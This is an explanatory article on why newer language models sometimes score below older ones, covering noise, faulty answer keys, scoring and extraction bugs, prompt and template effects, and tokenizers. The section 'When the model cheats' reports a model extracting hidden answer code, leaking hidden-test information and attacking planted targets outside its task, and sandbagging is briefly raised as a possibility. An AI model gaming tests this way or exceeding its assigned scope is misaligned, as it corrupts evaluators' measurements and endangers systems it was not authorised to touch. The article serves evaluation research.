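*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a new version of a model gets wrong a question that the old one got right. Researchers at Amazon trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, then trained it again, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Average accuracy stayed at 86.03%, yet 4.17% of all questions flipped from right to wrong, and as many must have flipped the other way.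 On another task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of questions flipped from right to wrong, eight times the gain.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the new model with a majority vote of five separately trained copies. Across seven tasks, this cut negative flips by 56% when the new model was the same size as the old one, but by only 21% when it was larger. Voting cancels out random differences between training runs, so more of the flips in the size upgrade probably had a systematic cause. Developers of today's largest models can hardly train five copies to run this test. Rerunning the finished model can't replace it, because these random differences are fixed during training.

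Balachandran and colleagues found flips in much larger models. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.4 points on MMMU because it gained and lost similar numbers of questions in every discipline. Some of those flips were probably prediction noise, since GPT-4 Turbo's results changed between identical runs on 10.7% of the questions sampled. On Kitab, where models list an author's books that meet some condition, GPT-4o's lists were clearly less complete than an earlier GPT-4's on 20.1% of queries and clearly more complete on 11.5%. Noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain that imbalance.

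In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to separate real changes from noise. A question counted as changed only if the difference between the old and new models was larger than their run-to-run variation would normally produce. By that standard, comparing a single run of each model was unreliable. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, this comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them were within the noise. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly had shifted.

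It is less clear how many of the losses were real. By Cacioli's measure, Qwen3 did worse than Qwen2.5 on 254 questions, but randomly swapping the version labels could produce up to 299 such losses. For Llama, the paper reports losses on 10.3% of the questions, or about 206, in one place and on 270 in another. Only 270 exceeds the 229 that swapping labels could produce.

Cacioli's data also show why lists of negative flips can mislead. Excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, Llama 3 answered 187 questions correctly at least eight times out of ten. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of them and reliably better on none. Scores that start near the top have little room to rise, so any set of questions chosen because the old model did well on them will tend to show losses. Evaluators also need to count the gains on the rest of the test.

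Because flips are so common, predicting which questions they will affect would be useful. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looks for warning signs in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It also includes the jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a more extreme case. The models in the five updates had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. Average accuracy gains ranged from 4 points (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) to 20 points (Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2).

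Each model answered every question once, on six tests of multiple-choice knowledge, mathematics and programming. Despite the overall gains, flips from right to wrong were frequent. In the HumanEval data, the old models solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the update, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu report flips as a share of the questions the old model got right, and Xie and colleagues as a share of all questions, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable.

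Sheng and Lu tried to predict the flips from how confident a model was in its answer, and from how much the two versions' outputs or internal states differed on the same question. They used the new model's confidence as a baseline and checked whether adding another signal improved the prediction. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranked a random flip above a random question that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

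On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 at predicting the flips, and adding other signals rarely helped. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new model's answer improved the predictions most often. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The old model's low confidence didn't explain the flips either, since it predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro, at 0.74 to 0.84, but hardly at all on HumanEval, at 0.44 to 0.64.

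These results also depend on the tester already knowing which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Each model answered only once, so some of the flips that Sheng and Lu tried to predict were probably noise, which no signal could have predicted. Evaluators still need repeated runs to separate real losses from accidents. Some flips also depend on the wording of the prompt.

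### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

A small drop in score means least when both models are near the top of a test, because few questions can then show a difference between them. Balachandran and colleagues noted in 2024 that several models already scored above 85% on MMLU, HumanEval and other standard tests, and that many of the reported improvements were only one or two points. Questions that neither model can answer can't show a difference either. In Cacioli's data, both versions were always right or both were always wrong on about half of the 2,000 questions for the Llama pair and two thirds for the Qwen pair.

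Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem when scores are near 100%, because the standard error is smaller there. Suppose an old model scores 97% on a 500-question test and the new one scores 95%, having lost 12 questions and gained 2. The paired test gives a z of 2.7, which looks convincing. The evaluator reads the 14 questions and finds that in 9 of the 12 losses the new model was right and the answer key was wrong. The old model may have matched the faulty key because it made the same mistake or because the test had leaked into its training data. Without those 9 questions, the new model has lost 3 and gained 2.

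Error bars would not have revealed this, because a faulty answer key gives the same wrong mark in every run. Reading 14 questions is quick and worth doing before looking for a deeper explanation. On a longer test, statistics can help choose which questions to read. NIST estimated the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 22 models, and suggests that such estimates can identify potentially faulty ones. Wang is more cautious, because noisy answers make it hard to say with confidence that any single question is faulty.

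### What a surviving drop looks like

A drop deserves further investigation if it is large, recurs when testers repeat the test, and is concentrated in a recognisable kind of question. Cacioli recounts an early example in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Even on a 50-question test, a drop of that size would be nearly four standard errors.

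To check whether a drop is repeatable, testers can run both models several times and compare the flips between the two models with the flips between runs of the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a control of this kind, which compares two samples from one model, so any apparent difference must be an error of the method. If the old model's answers vary between its own runs almost as much as they differ from the new model's answers, run-to-run variation can account for most of the flips.

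A drop can be clearer in one category of questions than in the whole test. Suppose that in the 400-question example, 16 of the 30 losses and only 2 of the 18 gains fall among 50 questions on laboratory methods. For those questions alone, z is 3.3, compared with 1.7 for the whole test. On the other 350 questions, the new model gained 16 and lost 14. But an evaluator who tries twenty ways of dividing the questions will probably find a group with a striking drop by chance, so evaluators have to fix the categories in advance or confirm the result on new questions.

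A pattern like this is stronger evidence against chance than for any particular cause. If the affected questions concern dangerous subjects, the pattern fits sandbagging, but it also fits safety training that makes the model refuse. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on how likely sandbagging was to begin with. Concentrated losses also occur in subjects where a model has no obvious reason to hide its ability. In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 improved on its predecessor in law, psychology and economics but got worse in physics, while Qwen3 improved in physics and got worse in law.

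## Answer formats and scoring rules

A drop in score that recurs in every run can still come from the scoring, because a harness that can't parse a certain style of answer will fail on it every time. Comparisons between model generations are especially prone to this problem, because post-training changes how a model formats its answers as well as how good they are.

### From a model's text to a score

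Most harnesses find the answer with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. *ABCD* (2026), a paper on biases in multiple-choice tests, lists the patterns it used for MMLU-Pro. The program first looks for whatever follows the last "answer is" in the response. If that phrase is missing, it tries "Answer:", then the text of each answer option, and finally the last sentence of the response. If it still has no answer, it picks an option at random. With ten options, a model would score about 10% even if the program never found its answers.

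The next step is normalisation, which puts the extracted answer and the answer key into the same form, for example by removing punctuation or writing 10 and 10.0 the same way. Mistakes in this step can affect scores for whole languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a scoring program for mathematics problems that always treated a full stop as the decimal point. French and German normally use a comma, so the program could reject correct answers written that way.

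The harness then compares the two answers. It may require an exact match, give partial credit for shared words, use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, or have another language model judge them. Some testers combine methods. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a program tried five patterns on each multiple-choice response, and then GPT-4o-mini read the response and named the letter. The program's result counted only if GPT-4o-mini gave no letter.

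Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The usual causes were differences in language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four configurations of checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. That audit also found a checker that accepted wrong answers if they were off by one and the correct number was 10,000 or more.

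If a scoring program rejects one in ten correct answers from every model, all the scores fall but their order stays the same. To make a stronger model score below a weaker one, the program has to reject a larger share of the stronger model's correct answers.

### When the stronger model loses more points

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how many points 36 open models lost in this way on 15 tests. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, then scored the responses with regular expressions and standard matching rules. They also had a large language model judge the same responses. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 97.5% of the time, so the difference between the two scores is a good estimate of how many points each model lost because of the scoring rules.

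| Model | Points lost on multiple choice | Points lost on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 23.8 | 10.3 |

On mathematics, the larger Llama model lost 25 points more than the smaller one, so it would have scored lower unless its real lead was bigger than that. Nearly all of its loss came from answers the scoring program could not find. On multiple choice, by contrast, the program almost always found Qwen-3 32B's answer but then failed to match it to the key, as might happen if a model wrote out the option's text after the letter. The scoring rules lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models.

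The table also shows that size alone does not predict the loss. On multiple choice, only the smaller Llama model lost points, and larger models generally made fewer formatting errors. An evaluator therefore has to check the two models being compared and can't apply a standard correction for size.

In mathematics, stronger models' correct answers can be harder to score. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers when they came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the most complex problems, which only strong models solve and whose correct answers the rules tend to misjudge. These errors would usually shrink a stronger model's lead without reversing it, because the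 weaker model scores nothing on those problems either. But the stronger model would still fall short of its baseline.

Changing the scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares two other models on the knowledge test MMLU. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B when the answers were graded with regular expressions, but Qwen-3-32B scored higher when either people or a language model graded them.

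On other tests, better extraction changes little. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 (1 means the same order) between model rankings before and after researchers improved answer extraction on a set of Korean tests. So an evaluator who suspects that bad extraction caused a score drop still has to confirm it, usually by reading some of the answers the program rejected.

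### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A well-known dispute over whether a model had declined was largely about scoring. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, they asked each model whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal. They also gave the models 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

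Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They objected to the programming result because the June version had added text around its code. It put three backquote marks before and after each program, which many chat interfaces use to format code but which stop the program from running. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and submitted the programs again, the apparent collapse disappeared. The March version still solved 52% of the problems, and the June version now solved 70%. The difference is only nine problems, slightly too few to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison.

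Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. When they tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Because the original test used only primes, a change in the model's usual guess looked like the loss of a skill. In their view, none of the versions could tell whether a number was prime.

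Chen and colleagues revised the paper on August 1 in response, as AI as Normal Technology notes. The version from October 2023 has 500 primes and 500 composites. Its breakdown of GPT-4's answers gives these accuracies:

| Numbers tested | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (The paper's text gives 99.7%, but the two figures it adds sum to 98.7%.) Guessing would produce about 51% accuracy on a balanced test, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the June version.

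Narayanan and Kapoor were less clearly right about the March version, which recognised 70% of the composites in Chen and colleagues' revised test. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. The March version could apparently recognise an easy composite, such as 16,450, but not a hard one. For 19,997, which is prime, it listed the primes it would have to divide by, then gave the right answer without doing the divisions.

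Both versions received a prompt to think step by step, but the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four, barely enough for a yes or no. Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap with the request came from the March version writing out its reasoning when the June version did not.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed and that nothing suggested a loss of capability. That is fair, but the results don't show that the June version had kept the ability either. To find out, testers would have had to score its answers to a prompt that made it write out its steps.

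Chen and colleagues had a reasonable reply on the programming test, because the prompt had told the model to produce only code. Software that passes a model's output straight to another program breaks if the output contains anything else. The right score, 10% or 70%, depends on what the tester wants to know. For a safety evaluator testing whether a model can write harmful code, it is 70%, since anyone can delete a few backquotes.

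Other results in the paper show that even a very small formatting change can matter. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter. Formatting can also make a new model look better than it is. In a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between March and June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it.

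### Two faults on a public leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a widely used ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Soon after adding the DROP reading test, it noticed that most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that the company found the problem by comparing each model's DROP score with its average on four other tests. It expected better models to do better on DROP as well, but only a few did. A user who had found Falcon 180B far better than the much smaller Qwen 14B also complained to Hugging Face that DROP had left little correlation between the rankings and real performance.

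One cause was how the program normalised numbers. It converted a number such as 10 into 10.0 before comparing it with the key, but not if a line break followed the number. A model that wrote "10" and then started a new line got no credit, because its 10 did not match the key's 10.0.

The harness also stopped recording a model's text at the first full stop. It recorded 12.25 as 12, and no model was marked correct on any question whose answer had a decimal point. The rule also hurt the better models because they imitated the prompt's worked examples so closely that they wrote another passage and question after their answer. The harness recorded this extra text too, up to the first full stop.

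The extra words lowered the score because DROP gives partial credit with a measure called F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the key with the share of the key's words that the model gave. Suppose the key is one word, and a model gives that word followed by nine others. The first share is 1/10 and the second is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18

A weaker model that gave the same answer and stopped would get 1.

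When Hugging Face cut the stored answers at the first line break and recalculated the DROP scores, they correlated well with the models' other results. But this could not recover the decimals that the harness had cut off. A proper fix would have required rerunning more than half of the examples at great expense, so the company removed DROP from the leaderboard. The harness had followed the official DROP scoring code very closely, which shows that an evaluator can reproduce a benchmark faithfully and still get misleading scores.

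The leaderboard's mathematics test had a similar problem. It had 1,324 difficult questions, and models had to end each response in the exact form "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." The old scoring program often failed to find answers that a model introduced in another way. Even when it found them, it could not always read intervals or percentages, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

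Hugging Face became suspicious because Qwen models scored far lower on its Open LLM Leaderboard than in their developer's own tests. In February 2025, *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reported new results for all 3,751 models, scored with a more flexible program. On average, models received credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put the final answer in a typeset box, a common convention in mathematics, and the old program could not extract it.

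The new scores changed the top 20 in mathematics, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which combined several tests, the top four stayed the same, but many models further down moved by 200 places or more. A DeepSeek model's low rank under the old program was therefore weak evidence of its ability in mathematics.

Math-Verify, the new program, can also reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three checkers, including Math-Verify, and found that they missed up to 22% of correct answers on the hardest set of mathematics problems. Math-Verify can do much worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared a checker based on it with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50,000 answers from many subjects. On average, the checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini judged correct. Gemini may have wrongly accepted some of the answers that the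 checker rejected, but probably not most of them.

### Model graders and the length of an answer

Language models are better than rule-based programs at recognising a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but they make other mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which a strict rule-based program rejected a correct formula because it was in a typeset box, while OpenAI's o3 accepted it but also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions. Huang and colleagues found that graders that write out their reasoning could be fooled by responses containing empty characters or garbled text. They also tested a sensible compromise, which is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. This recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were right.

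For long written answers, there is often no single correct text to match. On HealthBench, the grader scores each health answer against a list of criteria. A longer response has more chances to meet them, whether or not the extra text is useful to the reader. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length in its Astra system card. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the standard version of HealthBench, the adjustment is 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below that:

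adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5's responses averaged 2,313 characters and had a raw score of 58.4. Responses from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 1,764 characters and scored 55.6, or 2.8 points lower. The formula subtracts 1.9 points from GPT-5.5's score and adds 1.4 to Sol's, which puts Sol half a point ahead.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
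|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Sol's raw score was also 3.1 points below that of Terra, a smaller model of the same generation, and the adjustment makes them equal. Astra's raw score, as OpenAI later corrected it, was below both GPT-5.5's and Terra's. After the adjustment, Astra leads the other three.

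The reversal depends on the size of the length penalty. Sol's answers were 549 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's, so any rate above about 2.55 points per 500 characters puts Sol ahead. OpenAI uses a rate of 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' questions. At that rate, Sol would still trail on the standard test by 1.2 points. The adjustment shows that length could account for the whole drop, but not that the missing text was worthless. OpenAI says that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information.

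Other testers have adopted the adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional because length can influence automated grading. OpenAI did not tell the models about the penalty in the prompts. Asking both models for answers of about the same length and comparing the raw scores would test ability more directly.

### When the model cheats

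Rules about what counts as a fair solution can also lower a stronger model's score. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

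METR calculated Sol's time horizon, here the length of task that it completes half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, at about 12 hours. Sol therefore scored slightly lower by the standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* described the two models as roughly on par. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6.

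METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher estimates exceed that limit. The lowest estimate's interval runs from well below the figure for Opus 4.6 to more than three times that figure. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI.

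The way a tester treats cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three, and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the four attempts. The 30% figure assumes that the model could not have solved any of the four honestly, and the 70% figure assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves less data, and in Sol's case it left none for several of the most informative long tasks.

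Detecting cheating also takes judgement. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before anyone changes a score. If reviewers find cheating more easily in one model than in another, the first model will get a lower score for the same conduct. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

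A newer model can score lower because it cheats less. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and planted a second target in the surrounding test software, which was outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of attempts. Astra, the newer model, never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts. On a test that accepted such shortcuts as solutions, Astra could have scored far below Sol without being worse at hacking.

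## Prompts, chat templates, tokenizers and test settings

Even when a program scores every answer correctly, a comparison can be unfair if one model worked under worse conditions than the other. DeepSWE, the coding test on which Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra four points behind its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may be an example. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra ahead on version 1.1 of the test, by 74.1% to 72.7%. Sol's score is almost the same in both sources, but Astra's is six points higher in OpenAI's table. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, the interface other programs use to reach a model. Those choices may explain the difference, but so could chance or a different version of the test.

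### How an old prompt favours the old model

Testers often choose a prompt by trying several versions on the model they have and keeping the one that works best. That version makes up for the model's weaknesses, such as by warning it not to skip steps. A newer model may not need the warning, or may take it too far. If the testers reuse the prompt unchanged, they are comparing the two models on a prompt optimized only for the old one.

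*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) measured this with five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released between March 2022 and September 2023. The models labelled two collections of online comments as toxic (insulting or abusive) or non-toxic: 1,000 general comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for software developers. The researchers tried four prompts and treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update. In 55% of cases, the same update helped some prompts and hurt others on the same collection. The simplest prompt lost accuracy in 75% of the updates, while a prompt with two worked examples lost accuracy in 45%.

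One update shows what this can do to a comparison. These are the accuracies on the general comments:

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 86.2% | 68.8% |
| Simple instruction, placed after the comment | 81.4% | 51.8% |
| Detailed instruction | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Simple instruction with two examples | 93.3% | 82.0% |

The detailed instruction was the best prompt for the older model. A tester who used it for both models would report a drop of 20.5 points, compared with 11.8 points if each model were given its best prompt of the four.

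The newer model did worse with all four prompts, so the choice of prompt explains only part of the drop. Accuracy is also a poor measure of skill here, because 959 of the 1,000 comments were non-toxic. A program that labelled everything non-toxic would score 95.9%, more than any of the models. An earlier update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised accuracy on these comments by an average of 11.8 points. It lowered accuracy by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions, 43% of which were toxic. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method caused this, but a model that had only become less likely to call a text toxic would produce the same pattern. Similarly, a change in GPT-4's usual guess once looked like a collapse in its ability to recognise primes.

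Newer models show the same dependence on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested 23 models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted how often its grade exactly matched a human assessor's. They used two prompts. With UMBRELA, the model is given the criteria and chooses a grade. With EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers each of a list of questions that a relevant passage should answer, and those ratings determine the grade. The oldest model in each family wrote the questions, and its successors reused them.

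| Update | Agreement with UMBRELA | Agreement with EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.8% to 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

These results are for the 2019 edition of the test, and the scores differed in the same directions in the 2020 edition. A tester who used only UMBRELA would conclude that GPT-5 Mini was much worse than its predecessor, but one who used only EXAM would conclude that it was better. Qwen3.5-9B was the best of the five Qwen models with EXAM and the second worst with UMBRELA.

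Yu and colleagues also counted the passages that the older model graded correctly and the newer one did not. In the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, these losses were 28.0% of passages with the UMBRELA prompt and 11.5% with EXAM. In the update to Gemini 3.5 Flash, UMBRELA had the smaller losses, at 4.8% compared with 11.5% for EXAM. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right, but it must be a share of all grades, because the score fell by more than 20 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

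GPT-5 Mini may have been able to judge relevance about as well as GPT-4o Mini despite its lower score. With UMBRELA on the 2020 edition, its exact agreement with the human assessors was 22 points lower, but its grades correlated with theirs almost as strongly (0.544, against 0.550 for GPT-4o Mini). Correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together, and it ignores a constant difference in strictness. So GPT-5 Mini may have used the scale differently from the human assessors. If so, a prompt that defined each grade more clearly might recover much of the lost score. The gap in correlation was larger on the 2019 edition, where GPT-5 Mini had 0.557 and GPT-4o Mini had 0.609.

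The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models to find out why the newer ones misgraded passages that the older ones had graded correctly. With UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31.3% of these errors). With EXAM, it was dismissing slightly relevant passages as irrelevant (33.3%), and in another 18.3% the model's grade contradicted its reasoning. Badly formatted answers caused 4.6% of the errors with UMBRELA and none with EXAM, so faulty answer extraction was at most a small part of the problem. These diagnoses are tentative because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under test and the researchers checked only 50 of nearly 12,000 by hand.

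### Spaces, separators and layout

Changing a prompt's format without changing its wording can also change a score. In the best-known early work on this, Sclar and colleagues varied details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, they found differences of up to 76 points between formats for Llama-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was only 6.4. The extreme figures come from comparing the best and worst of many formats on one task, and few testers would pick the worst by chance. Still, GPT-3.5's median difference is larger than many published differences between model generations.

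Those models are old, and later ones seem less sensitive to prompt formatting, though not immune. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which He and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was best for both models, and the more capable GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

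*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) is a larger study, covering 140,000 responses from four models on seven tasks. It put the same questions into five kinds of wrapper, the fixed text and layout around a question, and found that some models were far more sensitive to the choice of wrapper than others. Much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the scoring program could read the answers. A bad prompt format therefore lowers scores partly by causing the same extraction failures that affect models with unusual answer styles.

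Models that look equally able can differ in their sensitivity to format requirements. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on a set of hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged dramatically when they had to follow a required format. A tester who ran only the constrained version could mistake that difference for one in mathematical ability.

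### Chat templates

The chat template adds formatting that the person writing the prompt usually doesn't see. If the prompt is "Name the capital of Australia.", the template puts a marker before it to open the user's turn and another after it to close that turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model learned in post-training that an answer follows this last marker, so it writes "Canberra" and then a marker that ends its own turn. Generation stops when the harness detects this end marker.

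Different model families use different markers, and a developer may change them between generations. If the harness applies the old template to a new model, the new tokenizer may split the markers into ordinary letters and punctuation. The model can still read the question and may well answer it, but without the marker that opens its own turn, it may continue the user's message instead. It may also end its answer with a marker that the harness does not treat as a stop signal. The model then keeps generating text, perhaps an invented second question and answer, until it reaches the token limit, and a program that extracts the last answer will pick the wrong one.

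Leaving out the template causes a different bias. Base models only continue a text, so testers give them plain text with the answer left blank. A chat model given the same plain text is working outside the format it learned. Ma and colleagues compared five models, three of which continued plain text and two of which took chat messages, so six of the ten model pairs differed in format as well. They caution that they sent each prompt as a single user request and that other arrangements might favour different prompts.

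When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it did not know the tool-use formats that o1 had learned in training. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card reporting that METR judged about 70% of the model's failures to be probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR had adapted its software to the model before these failures occurred. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, its score is 40%, but its real ability could be as high as 82%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that gets past a tool error can still fail the task.

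### Tokenizers

Two models can receive the same characters and still process different input, because each has its own tokenizer. For example, one tokenizer may split 1234567 into seven single digits, while another may take three digits at a time from the left, giving 123, 456 and 7, which does not match the usual grouping of 1,234,567. With the second tokenizer, the way the last three digits are split depends on the length of the number, which makes it harder for a model to learn how to add or carry.

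Spaces can matter as well. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "Canberra" with a space in front is a different token from "Canberra" without one. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the model can continue with the token that includes the space. If there is a trailing space after the colon, which is hard to see on a screen, the space has already been used and the model has to continue from a point that was rare in its training data.

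Some multiple-choice tests don't ask the model to write anything. The harness instead calculates how probable the model finds each answer option and takes the most probable one as its choice. The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to get low values. Some harnesses compensate by averaging the logarithm over the number of tokens, n:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

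When a harness scores each answer option by its log-probability divided by its number of tokens, the result depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.01. If the tokenizer splits the correct option into two tokens and the wrong one into three, the geometric mean probabilities per token are 0.14 and 0.22, and the harness records the wrong answer. If it splits both into two, the means are 0.14 and 0.10, and the harness records the right one. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this dependence.

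A new tokenizer also changes how much text fits within a token limit. If it uses 25% more tokens for the same text, an 8,000-token limit holds only as much text as 6,400 tokens did before. Prompts with the same number of characters can also differ in tokens, so *Format Sensitivity Index* padded all prompts to the same character count and then recorded how many tokens each contained.

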